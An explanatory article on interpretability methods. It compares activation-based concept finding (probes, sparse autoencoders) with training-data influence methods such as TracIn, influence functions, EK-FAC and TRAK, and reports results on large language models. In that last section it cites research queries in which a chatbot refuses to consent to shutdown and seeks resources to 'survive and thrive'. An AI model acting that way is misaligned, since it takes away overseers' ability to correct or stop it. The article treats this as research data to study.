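# Finding a model's concepts through training-data influence and through activations

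## Two ways to ask what a model has learned

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it, called weights. A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) that might come next. Training sets the weights using examples, each of which is a stretch of text and the token that followed it. The loss on an example is a number that rises as the model's probability for that token falls. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Training nudges the weights in the direction opposite the gradient and repeats this with more examples, many thousands of times.

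When the trained model runs on a text, each layer computes a vector called an activation at each token, which later layers use. Activations vary with the input even though the weights are fixed.

A concept, here, is a pattern that people can name and that a model may have learned to treat as one thing. One example is the closing quotation mark in a sentence like "I'm leaving," she said. To have a low loss on such prose, a model must predict roughly where the closing mark goes. Nobody programs in a rule for this, and the model has to use context because the plain keyboard mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a quotation. Other examples are snakes in photographs and sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter its user.

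To find evidence that a model has such a concept, most researchers look in its activations for some trace that differs between opening and closing marks. Others look in the training data for the examples that shaped how the model handles quotation marks, or for sets of examples that affect it in the same way. These are different kinds of evidence, so they may not lead to the same concepts.

### Reading concepts from activations

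The simplest tool for finding concepts through activations is the linear probe. To build one for closing quotation marks, a researcher collects texts, labels every quotation mark in them as opening or closing, runs the model over the texts and saves the activation h that a chosen layer computes at each mark. The probe is a linear classifier that computes a score, w · h + b, where w is a vector of the same length as h and b is a number. A positive score counts as "closing". The researcher trains the probe by choosing w and b to make few errors on the labelled marks, without changing the language model's weights, and then measures its accuracy on marks held back from training.

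A probe can reach high accuracy by memorising individual tokens. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia-14M, a small language model whose vocabulary includes tokens that join a comma or a full stop to a quotation mark. In American typesetting such a token nearly always closes a quotation, so a probe could memorise a few of these tokens and do well without using the context. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed checking for this with a control task, which gives each word a random label and trains the same kind of probe on those labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. A probe that reached 95% on the real task and 90% on the control would have a selectivity of only 5 points, and memorisation could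 explain most of its success.

A probe also yields a concept direction. The activations that score exactly zero form a flat boundary, and w is the vector perpendicular to it. Moving an activation along w raises the score faster than moving it the same distance in any other direction. Researchers therefore treat w as the direction of the concept, and measure how strongly the concept is present in a new activation by taking its dot product with w. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) did this for snakes in an image classifier in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*. They trained the probe on 4,374 images, half from 17 classes of snake and half of other things. A simpler method uses no classifier and subtracts the average activation on inputs without the concept from the average on inputs with it. Both methods assume that the concept lies along a straight line in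 activation space. Barez and colleagues consider this a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they cite several counterexamples.

A probe can only find a concept that somebody thought to label. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) remove that restriction. An SAE is a small network trained on the activations of one layer, and it has two parts. The encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list of numbers, z, most of which are zero. The decoder holds one direction in activation space for each entry of z, multiplies each direction by its entry and adds up the results to rebuild h. In its standard form, training minimises

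‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where D(z) is the rebuilt activation. The left-hand term penalises errors in rebuilding, the right-hand term penalises the total size of the entries in z, and λ sets the balance between them. The penalty on z pushes the SAE to explain each activation with a handful of directions out of a large stock. The SAEs that Gordon and colleagues used for comparison had 32,768 directions for activations of only 512 numbers.

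Each of those directions is a feature. The training uses no labels, so the features come without names. To find out what a feature stands for, a person or another language model reads the passages on which its entry in z is largest and writes a description. If those passages all end at a closing quotation mark, the feature is named "closing quotation mark." There may be no feature that matches the concept a researcher has in mind.

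### Decodable or used

Suppose the quotation-mark probe does very well, including on the control task. This shows that the concept is decodable, meaning the layer's activations contain enough information to tell closing marks from opening ones. It doesn't show that the model uses that information to predict the next token, since the later layers' computations may not depend on it.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help with any answer. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences with about 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and did about as well on models trained on mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When the models started with random word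 vectors instead, accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%.

To show that a model uses a concept, researchers have to intervene. One way is to subtract the part of the activation h that lies along the concept direction w while the model is running, and see whether the output gets worse. If it does, the deleted information was contributing, assuming the deletion damaged nothing else. If the output stays the same, that is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the information, since it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

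The experiment closest to the quotation-mark case uses brackets. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained tiny two-layer transformers (the standard design for language models) on strings of nested brackets, in which each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. Probes could read the depth of nesting from the activations, with a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder versions of the task. On those versions, deleting the depth directions did not reduce the models' accuracy. The researchers then tested attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. When they blocked it between each closing position and its matching opener, accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by 97 percentage points, whereas blocking a random connection reduced accuracy by about one point.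 Further interventions suggested that depth information plays some part in determining where attention goes, so the models may use it even though they don't need it to stay accurate.

The gap also affects which direction a researcher ends up with. The layer where a probe does best can be one where changing the representation has no effect on the output. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examined how a model represents the expertise it infers in its conversation partner. This was easiest to decode at layer 8, but changing it affected the output only from around layer 36. That result comes from one model and 28 base conversations. Even within a layer, the features best aligned with the probe's normal vector may not be the ones that most affect the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a true/false probe down into SAE features and switched some of them off. Switching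 off features chosen with the help of their activation statistics changed the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as switching off the features best aligned with the probe.

Sometimes a concept is both decodable and used, and the clearest example is closing quotation marks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, which leaves few enough connections to follow by hand. A Python string must close with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. In one of these models, a neuron in the first layer responds to an opening mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. In a later layer, attention uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second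 neuron's signal forward to choose the matching close. When the researchers froze everything outside such circuits at its average value, the models could still do their tasks, and when they removed only the circuits, performance collapsed. Circuits in ordinary models with the same loss were about 16 times larger, which makes them much harder to analyze this way.

### Starting from the training data

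The influence approach is to ask how the model would behave if it had not seen a particular training example. Researchers could, for instance, remove one page of dialogue from the training text, retrain the model from scratch and compare the two models on a new sentence that is about to close a quotation. The difference in their behaviour is the influence of that page. Researchers often consider a smaller change, giving the example slightly more or less weight in training. The new sentence is called the query, and the number whose change they want to explain is called the observable. The observable is usually the loss on the query, but it could also be the activation along a concept direction.

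Measuring this directly would take one training run per example, and chance differences between runs, such as the order of the data, could still be larger than the effect of a single page. Barez and colleagues describe a method called datamodels, which trains many models on random subsets of the data and fits a linear regression to predict an output from the list of examples in each subset. The coefficient for each example is its estimated influence. This still takes far too much computation for a large model, so most methods estimate the change without retraining, using gradients or how losses move when the weights vary slightly.

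A probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information it finds, whereas an influence score estimates a causal effect, namely how the model would change if the training data changed. But the score applies to a whole training example, and doesn't show which part of it mattered. From a page of dialogue, a model can learn punctuation, but also names, spelling and whatever the characters are discussing. And when a pattern is as common as closing quotation marks, removing any single page may change almost nothing, because the model can learn the pattern from so many others.

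### Three uses of influence

The most familiar use of influence is to list the training examples behind one output. The researcher picks a query, such as a sentence where the model correctly closed a quotation, and ranks the training examples by their influence on it. If the top passages are all dialogue, someone reading them may suspect that the model has learned something general about quotations, but this is the reader's own inference from a single query.

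Researchers can also use influence to group examples. They record a profile of each example's effects on the model and put examples with similar profiles together. If the members of a group share a pattern that people can name, that pattern is a candidate concept. Gordon and colleagues did this for 780,000 tokens in context. Their profiles consist of susceptibilities, each of which measures how one component of the model responds when a given token in its context gets more weight in the data. Although nobody had labelled the quotation marks beforehand, closing marks fell into different groups from opening ones, which use the same character. Another group consisted mostly of quotation marks from computer code and web-page markup. Grouping is therefore the natural counterpart of the sparse autoencoder, which also starts without labels and produces candidate concepts.

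Finally, researchers can trace a concept they have already found in the activations back to the training data. Konz and colleagues first trained a snake probe, then ranked the classifier's original training images by their influence on the probe's output. This hybrid of the two approaches is useful for learning where a concept came from, but it cannot independently test the probe, because the probe supplies the concept. If a snake probe had actually learned to detect dry grass, the tracing would return pictures of dry grass, and the two results would match even though the concept was wrong. This experiment depended on the probes in another way too, since the attribution step needed a snake or non-snake label for every image and the researchers took those labels from one of the trained probes.

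### What agreement could mean

The weakest kind of agreement is that both approaches find the same concepts. Gordon and colleagues compared their 510 groups with SAE features and found matches for 259, counting a match when a feature was unusually active on at least 80% of the tokens sampled from a group. They list no matching feature for any of the five groups of closing quotation marks in ordinary text. The features came from a larger model in the same family, and an SAE may split across several features what the grouping puts in one group, so a missing match doesn't show that the group is spurious or that the SAE missed something real.

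The two approaches could also agree on which training examples rank highest. To check, a researcher can sort the training data by how strongly each passage activates the concept direction, sort it again by influence, and compare the tops of the two lists. The lists will probably differ somewhat even when both methods work. For example, a passage full of closing quotation marks may activate the direction strongly. But if the model already predicts each mark with near certainty, the losses on those marks have almost no gradient, so an influence score computed from gradients at the end of training will be close to zero.

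The most demanding way to compare the two methods is to check whether they predict the same result from retraining. For each method, the researcher removes the examples it identifies as responsible (or adds more like them), retrains the model and measures whether it still closes its quotations. Two identical lists could both fail this test, and two quite different lists could pass it equally well, since many sets of passages can teach the same punctuation.

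## How TracIn and influence functions score a training example

The direct way to measure a training example's influence is to delete it and retrain the model, which is called leave-one-out retraining. This takes a lot of computation even for tiny models. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) tried it on an image classifier with only 2,616 weights, trained on a tenth of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They still removed just 100 images, one at a time, and started each retraining from the weights they already had.

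Leave-one-out also gives odd scores when the training data contain duplicates. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* that deleting one of two identical examples will probably change nothing, even if the pair matters a great deal. Each copy then gets a score of zero.

TracIn and influence functions both avoid retraining by using gradients, but they don't estimate the same thing.

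### TracIn

TracIn, the method of Pruthi and colleagues, starts from a single step of training. Write θ for the model's weights, g_z for the gradient of the loss on a training example z, and g_q for the gradient of the loss on the query q. A training step on z changes the weights by −η g_z, where η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. For a small enough step, the query loss changes by roughly its own gradient times the change in the weights:

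change in query loss ≈ g_q · (−η g_z) = −η (g_q · g_z).

So the query loss falls by about η times the dot product of the two gradients. If the dot product is positive, the step on z also lowered the loss on q, and if it is negative, the step raised it. If the two gradients are perpendicular, the step left the loss on q roughly unchanged.

TracIn adds up these amounts over every step that used z. When a step uses a batch of b examples, each example's amount is multiplied by 1/b. If each step used one example and the scores used the exact changes in loss instead of the approximation, the scores of all the training examples would sum to the total fall in the query loss over training. TracIn therefore divides the credit for one training run among its examples, whereas leave-one-out compares two runs. Under TracIn, two copies of a page of dialogue can both receive credit for teaching the model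 to close quotations.

Replaying every step is impractical, so researchers use checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save at intervals during training. The practical formula is

TracIn(z, q) = Σᵢ ηᵢ g_z(θᵢ) · g_q(θᵢ),

where θᵢ is the i-th checkpoint and ηᵢ is the learning rate around that time. This version has a side benefit, which the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes. Under the step-by-step version, two identical examples almost always get different scores, because the model meets them at different moments. The checkpoint version scores them equally.

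The approximation is accurate for a single step. On a digit classifier with 240,000 weights, Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual changes in loss at each step. The choice of checkpoints matters more. A single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last checkpoint did, because by the end of training the losses have flattened out and the gradients are small. Many researchers still use only the last checkpoint because it takes less compute. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) calls this shortcut GradDot and notes the known problem that a few outlying examples with very large gradients can look influential for almost any query.

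### Influence functions

Influence functions come from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang brought them into deep learning. They are computed from the weights at the end of training. Suppose these weights, θ*, minimise the total loss R(θ), the sum of the losses on all the training examples. Giving example z a little extra weight ε changes the quantity to minimise to R(θ) + ε L(z, θ), where L(z, θ) is the loss on z. The minimum then moves slightly, from θ* to θ* + Δ, and the influence function estimates Δ.

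At any minimum the gradient is zero, so at the new one

∇R(θ* + Δ) + ε ∇L(z, θ* + Δ) = 0.

The gradient of R was zero at θ*, and close by it grows in proportion to the distance moved. The constant of proportionality is the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The first term is therefore about HΔ and the second about ε g_z. Solving for the movement gives Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ g_z. Multiplying by the query gradient, as for TracIn, gives the predicted change in the query loss per unit of extra weight:

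influence of z on q = −g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_z.

Setting ε to 1 adds a second copy of z, and setting it to −1 deletes z. Koh and Liang define H using the average loss over n examples, so in their version deleting z means setting ε to −1/n.

For an observable other than the loss, such as the activation along a concept direction, researchers replace g_q with the gradient of that observable.

Papers differ on the sign of a helpful example's score. If the influence formula has a minus sign and the observable is the query loss, a helpful example has a negative score, because giving it more weight lowers the loss. TracIn gives helpful examples positive scores, and Pruthi and colleagues call these examples proponents and those with negative scores opponents. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, omit the minus sign. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization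 with Influence Functions*, keep it, but their observable is the log-probability of an answer, which rises as the loss falls, so helpful examples have positive scores. A reader comparing two rankings should check both the minus sign and the observable before concluding that the rankings disagree.

### A worked example

The inverse Hessian can reverse the ranking of training examples. Suppose a model has two weights, a query has gradient (1, 1), and training examples A and B have gradients (2, 0) and (0, 1). The Hessian of the summed loss is diagonal, with entries 4 and 1, so the loss curves four times as sharply along the first weight as along the second.

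| Score | A | B | Ranked first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient dot product | 2 | 1 | A |
| Influence function | −0.5 | −1 | B |
| Influence function, damping of 5 | −0.22 | −0.17 | A |

In the first row, A scores higher because its gradient is twice as long. Scaling both gradients to the same length turns the dot product into a cosine, and the two examples then tie at 0.71. *Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled comparison of attribution methods, uses a cosine score to keep outliers with large gradients from dominating.

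The calculation in the second row accounts for how far each weight would move. A pushes on the first weight with a force of 2, but the rest of the training data hold that weight in place with a stiffness of 4, so it moves by only 0.5. B pushes on the second weight with a force of 1 against a stiffness of 1, so that weight moves by 1. The query depends equally on both weights, so B has more effect. Koh and Liang describe the Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. They also show that leaving it out can get the direction of an effect wrong. When they left it out for a simple classifier that told 1s from 7s, every training image with the query's label looked helpful, though many were harmful.

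The last row adds damping, a constant λ added to every diagonal entry of the Hessian before inverting it. Researchers use damping because a network's Hessian may have entries (or, when it isn't diagonal, eigenvalues) that are zero or negative, and dividing by a number near zero produces enormous scores. Here a damping of 5 turns the stiffnesses 4 and 1 into 9 and 6. Their ratio falls from 4 to 1.5, so A's larger gradient gives it the higher score again, as it does for any damping above 2. As λ grows further, the scores approach being proportional to the plain dot products.

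Damping can therefore determine which examples look influential. Grosse and colleagues set it to a tenth of each layer's average eigenvalue, which would be 0.25 in this example and would keep B first. Other choices have larger effects. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, found that one damped inverse barely changed the direction of the query gradient (an alignment of 0.987 out of 1). The scores were little more than gradient dot products, despite the extra work of estimating curvature.

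Which of A and B ranks higher depends on how long training continues. Suppose a researcher gives one of the examples slightly more weight and continues training by gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.1. After one step, upweighting A lowers the query loss twice as much as upweighting B. But the model's first weight soon slows down while its second keeps moving, and by the seventh step B has the larger effect. The dot product measures the immediate effect of upweighting an example, and the undamped influence function measures the effect once training has converged. Damping gives something in between.

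### Approximating the Hessian with EK-FAC

For a model with p weights, the Hessian has p² entries. A model with a billion weights would have a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, too many to store or invert. Koh and Liang instead computed the product H⁻¹g_q directly, using an iterative procedure that never writes out H. They then took the dot product of this vector with each training gradient, so the procedure runs only once per query. But it can take thousands of iterations, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and it has to start again for every new query.

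EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces the Hessian with an approximation that takes little compute to invert. Grosse and colleagues used it to compute influence on language models with up to 52 billion weights.

The first simplification replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, G. This treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its weights near the trained model, and keeps only the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. G has no negative eigenvalues, so adding any positive damping makes it invertible. The next simplification ignores interactions between layers, which leaves one block of G for each layer.

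These blocks are still far too big to invert directly. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has a trillion entries. But for a single token, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's weight matrix is the product s hᵀ, where h is the activation entering the layer and s is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. K-FAC, the older method that EK-FAC improves on, assumes that h and s vary independently. The block then factors into two smaller matrices, the average of h hᵀ and the average of s sᵀ. Each has a million entries, and inverting both gives the inverse of the whole block.

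The independence assumption is often wrong, and it can give plausible directions but the wrong amount of curvature along each. The eigenvalue correction keeps the directions, which are combinations of the eigenvectors of the two small matrices, and measures the curvature along each one again. To do this, the researchers run the model on text, sample next tokens from the model's own predictions, compute the gradients for those tokens and average the squared gradient along each direction. The correction adds another million numbers for the layer.

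To score the training examples, the researchers rotate the query gradient into these directions, divide each component by its measured curvature plus the damping, and rotate the result back. Each example's score is the dot product of this vector with the example's gradient. Calculating all the training gradients also takes a lot of compute, which EK-FAC does not reduce.

Experimental results differ on how much the eigenvalue correction helps. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on 1,617 images of digits and found that more accurate curvature estimates consistently gave better influence scores. K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues accounted for most of the error. *Under the Influence* found no clear gain from the correction and used plain K-FAC, but it had already compressed its gradients, so both results may hold.

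The product s hᵀ also shows how influence relates to activations. Take two tokens, and let h₁ and h₂ be their activations entering a layer and s₁ and s₂ their gradients at its output. The dot product of their weight gradients at that layer equals

(h₁ · h₂)(s₁ · s₂).

The first factor measures how similar the activations are, which is the kind of similarity that probes and sparse autoencoders use. The second measures whether the same change to the layer's output would reduce the loss on both tokens. For closing quotation marks that the model already predicts well, the second factor is close to zero, however similar the activations are. For whole passages, the gradient dot product sums this expression over all pairs of tokens.

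### TRAK and the linear datamodelling score

TRAK, a method from Park and colleagues, compresses the gradients to make the computation manageable. It treats the model's output as a linear function of the weights near their trained values. For a classifier, this reduces the network to a logistic regression whose inputs are the network's gradients. TRAK then applies a good, long-established approximation to leave-one-out for logistic regression.

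The gradients are still as long as the list of weights, so TRAK multiplies each one by the same random matrix. The result is a much shorter vector, φ, and with high probability the dot products between these short vectors are close to the original ones, up to a common scale. If Φ is the table of short vectors for all the training examples, the score of example i for a query is

φ_qᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ (1 − pᵢ),

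where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer on example i. The small matrix ΦᵀΦ does the job of the Hessian. The factor 1 − pᵢ shrinks the scores of examples the model has already mastered.

TRAK averages over an ensemble of models, each trained on a random subset of the data, to reduce the effect of chance differences between training runs. Finally, it sets small scores to zero, on the assumption that each query depends on relatively few examples.

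To compare such methods, Park and colleagues introduced the linear datamodelling score. They draw many random subsets of the training data and train models on each. For a given query, an attribution method's prediction for a subset is the sum of its scores for the examples in that subset. The linear datamodelling score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the retrained models' losses (or other outputs), with the signs arranged so that better predictions give a higher number. A score of 1 means that the method put all the subsets in the right order. In their experiments, they used 100 subsets, each half the size of the full training set, and trained five models on each to average out the randomness, for a total of 500 models per task.

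This is easier to measure than leave-one-out because removing half of the data changes a model much more than removing one example. On image classification and on judging whether a sentence answers a question, TRAK did about as well as datamodels, the regression on thousands of retrained models, and ran 100 to 1,000 times faster. TracIn and the influence function estimates of the time did much worse. TracIn had done well in an earlier test of finding unusual examples, which is evidently a different task from predicting what retraining will do. In that test, Pruthi and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in a set of images and ranked every image by its influence on itself. More than 80% of the wrong labels were in the top fifth of TracIn's ranking, compared with less than half for the alternatives.

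The linear datamodelling score adds up the scores of individual examples, so a method gets no credit for detecting that two copies of a page are interchangeable and that removing both does harm even though removing either one alone doesn't. It also checks only the ordering of the subsets, so a method could overstate every effect tenfold and still score perfectly. Hardly anyone can afford to train 500 large language models to compute it.

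### What influence functions estimate

The derivation of the influence function assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that the Hessian there is invertible. Neural networks usually meet neither condition. They tend to have many more weights than the data can determine, so the weights can move in some directions without changing the loss. The Hessian is zero along those directions and has no inverse. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save money or avoid overfitting, and the curvature at that point may be negative in some directions.

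Koh and Liang deliberately tested influence functions on a classifier with 2,616 weights that had not converged. They needed damping of 0.01, but predicted and actual changes in loss still had a correlation of 0.86. In 2020, Basu, Pope and Feizi tested a wider range of networks, found that influence functions often failed to match leave-one-out retraining, and called them fragile.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) replied in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that influence functions accurately estimate something other than the effect of leave-one-out retraining. They identified five reasons for the mismatch. Leave-one-out retraining usually starts from new random weights, while an influence function describes a change near the trained ones. Damping penalizes changes to the weights. If the network hadn't converged, training it for longer also changes it for reasons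 unrelated to the missing example. The other two reasons are estimation errors, from treating the response as linear and from inverting the matrix imprecisely. In every network they tried, the first three reasons accounted for most of the mismatch.

They then defined the quantity that influence functions do approximate, the proximal Bregman response function. Start from the trained weights θˢ, whether or not they have converged, and find the weights θ that minimise

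(1/N) Σᵢ D(θ, θˢ; xᵢ) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖².

The term D measures how far the model's predictions on training input xᵢ have moved, so the sum penalises any change in behaviour on the N training inputs. The middle term rewards a higher loss on z, and the last term penalises movement of the weights. Together, they describe making a trained model forget z while otherwise changing it as little as possible. For small ε, the solution moves the weights by ε(G + λI)⁻¹g_z, where I is the identity matrix. This is the damped influence function with the opposite sign, because the example is being down-weighted. The damping λ sets how strongly moving the weights is penalised, so a damping of 0 and a damping of 5 correspond to different hypothetical changes to the model.

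Bae and colleagues removed 20 random images from MNIST, one at a time, and compared the influence estimates with three measures of the true effect of each removal. The table gives the correlations for five networks, from a multilayer perceptron to the deeper ResNet-20.

| Network | Retrained from the start | Retrained from the trained weights | Proximal Bregman response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
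| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

These numbers support the claim that influence functions approximate a definite quantity. They also confirm the original complaint, since the first column is almost no help in predicting what would happen if the model had never seen an example. The new target is convenient for checking approximations, and Grosse and colleagues used it to show that EK-FAC is more accurate than the gradient dot product. But a high correlation with the target shows only that the calculation is accurate, and they say they do not test how well the target captures what happens in training. They expect influence functions to miss large reorganisations, such as the formation of a complex circuit. This is a serious gap for research on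 concepts. An influence function can estimate how a model that already closes its quotations would shift if one page of dialogue counted for less, but it can't be relied on to show whether the model would have developed the concept without dialogue in its training data.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) offer a different defence in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. The initial weights and the order of the data are random, so a training set determines a distribution of possible models. They define an example's influence as the change in that distribution when the example is removed. On this view, leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy", because removing one example from a large dataset barely changes the distribution, and comparing one model trained with the example to one trained without it mostly measures random variation. This noise could partly explain the low correlations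 in the first two columns, though Bae and colleagues reduced it by starting every full retraining from the same initial weights.

Unrolled differentiation traces the effect of an example's weight through every step of training, which takes more computation than influence functions. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove that its answer converges to the influence function, plus a part along the flat directions, if the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, training settles into a local minimum, and some further technical conditions hold. The loss can be non-convex and have many minima. Where the Hessian has no inverse, the influence function uses a pseudoinverse, which ignores the flat directions. In a small regression experiment, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 90% late in training.

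The theorem handles a Hessian that has no inverse better than it handles a lack of convergence. It still requires training to run long enough to settle, so it doesn't cover a language model whose developer stops training early. Other methods estimate influence without inverting a Hessian, for example by measuring how losses vary together when the weights are randomly perturbed.

The distributional view also changes which examples count as influential. In one of Mlodozeniec and colleagues' small regression tasks, removing a certain data point hardly changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between training runs. The linear datamodelling score would not detect such an effect because it compares averages.

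Influence scores averaged over many possible models may be the wrong target for someone studying a particular one. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) instead fixes the initial weights and the order of the data, so that the model's output depends only on how much weight each example gets, and then differentiates through that one training run. To check the scores, it retrains from a saved state with the data in the same order. The scores apply only to that run, and the ranking of examples may not carry over to a model trained from another random start. A linear probe or a sparse autoencoder also describes a single trained model, so researchers comparing influence with activations need to decide whether the influence scores should describe that same model or the average of the models its data could have produced.

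## What influence functions return on large language models

Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to four language models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion weights. Nobody had done this before with a language model as large as even the smallest of the four. Each query was a prompt with a completion, and the observable was the log-probability of the completion. Grosse and colleagues looked for the passages of pretraining text that made each completion more likely. Some completions were plain facts, and others were chatbot replies, including one in which the chatbot refused to consent to being shut down.

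The scores describe the four pretrained models, but the chatbot was a larger, fine-tuned model. The scores are therefore relevant to how a model becomes able to give such a reply, but they don't explain why the chatbot gave it. The researchers also treated attention as fixed and computed influence only through the multilayer perceptron layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the weights.

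### Choosing which passages to score

EK-FAC makes the inverse Hessian tractable, but each candidate passage still needs its own gradient. Computing gradients for the whole pretraining corpus would have cost about as much as pretraining, which the researchers estimated at millions of dollars, and a simple implementation would repeat the computation for every query. They tried two ways to reduce this work.

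One method was to run a keyword search first and compute influence only for the top 10,000 passages for each query. The search used a variant of BM25, a standard formula that scores a passage by how many of the query's words it contains, with more credit for rare words. The drawback is that if every candidate shares words with the query, every top-ranked passage will too, whatever the model has learned. A passage on the same theme in different words never gets an influence score.

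The other method was query batching, in which the researchers compressed the query gradients so that hundreds fitted in memory, then computed each training gradient once and compared it with all of them. This let them scan at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens without a keyword filter, or about 5 billion tokens, which is a fraction of the corpus. Extrapolating from the distribution of scores, they estimated that for most queries about 5 million random passages would contain as many highly influential ones as the keyword search had found. They based most of their conclusions on these unfiltered scans.

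### Words or meaning

The top passages for the smallest and largest models were often very different.

| Query | Top passages, 810 million weights | Top passages, 52 billion weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot refuses to be shut down | Unrelated history and politics with words such as "existing" | Science fiction about a lonely computer, a man close to death in a desert |
| Word problem about selling hair clips | A lawsuit about clips on an elevator cable | Worked solutions to other maths problems |
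| Binary search code with meaningless variable names | Text repeating the letters A, B and C | Binary search written in another programming language |
| How inflation is measured | Economics text naming the Consumer Price Index | Economics text naming the Consumer Price Index |
| The Gettysburg Address | Near-identical copies | Near-identical copies |

Later papers summarise this study in opposite ways. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) says that token overlap is the best indicator of influence in small models, while more abstract similarity matters more in larger ones. Others summarise the study as showing that influence follows surface features. For role-play, maths and code, surface features dominate at 810 million weights and meaning dominates at 52 billion. For famous quotations, the most influential passages are near-copies at every model size.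 Simple factual queries can't show whether influence follows wording or meaning, because a passage that states the fact usually shares the query's words.

Influence across languages seems to increase gradually with model size. The researchers took the ten most influential English passages for two queries, translated the queries into Korean and Turkish, and measured the same passages' influence on the translated queries. This influence almost disappeared in the smallest model but grew with each increase in size, even though the passages and the translated queries shared hardly any words.

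Most of the other evidence on model size consists of examples the researchers chose. They usually skipped passages whose influence came from only a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant and the researchers could not tell whether they were errors or real influences. For the binary search query, they printed the third-ranked of the remaining passages to highlight an interesting case. However, crowdworkers who knew nothing about the experiment judged most of the top passages for seven queries to be relevant.

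Even in the largest model, which training passages rank as most influential depends on which layers are counted. In one query, the chatbot said it wanted resources "in order to survive and thrive". When the researchers counted only influence through the upper third of the layers, the top passage was business advice containing the words "survive and thrive". When they counted only the middle third, it was an essay on why a machine with a goal might resist being switched off. Someone using influence to find concepts therefore has to choose layers, as they would with a probe.

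Influence also depends on word order. The researchers invented a fact, that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and used the name as the completion. They then wrote possible training sentences and computed the influence each would have. Reworded sentences kept their influence as long as the name came after the description. When the name came first, influence fell sharply, and deleting the description made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. The pattern was the same for a query that translated English into Mandarin, where one influential passage scored 0.116 with the English first, 0.030 with the Mandarin first and 0.020 with the English removed.

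The reversed sentence keeps the original's words and meaning, so sharing both is not enough for influence. Grosse and colleagues suggest that a model represents earlier words in its lower layers and forms its predictions in its upper layers, so a change to one need not affect the other. They add that full training might still teach a model to reverse a fact in ways that influence functions miss.

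### Facts and procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the same method to compare recalling a fact with working out an answer. They asked two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions each. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or simple equations. The researchers then ranked 5 million pretraining documents (2.5 billion tokens) by their influence on each answer.

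They then searched the top 500 documents, the top 0.01%, for the answer to each question.

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion weights | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion weights | 30% | 0% |

The researchers chose questions so that each model would get half of them right. This made the larger model's questions more obscure, so its lower factual figure doesn't show that it depends less on documents that state facts. The sample did contain at least some of the reasoning answers. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a partial search found documents containing the result of a step, but these ranked below the top 500.

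The documents that ranked highly for reasoning questions often described a method. For the 20 slope questions, documents explaining how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematics, appeared in the top 100 for 16 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger.

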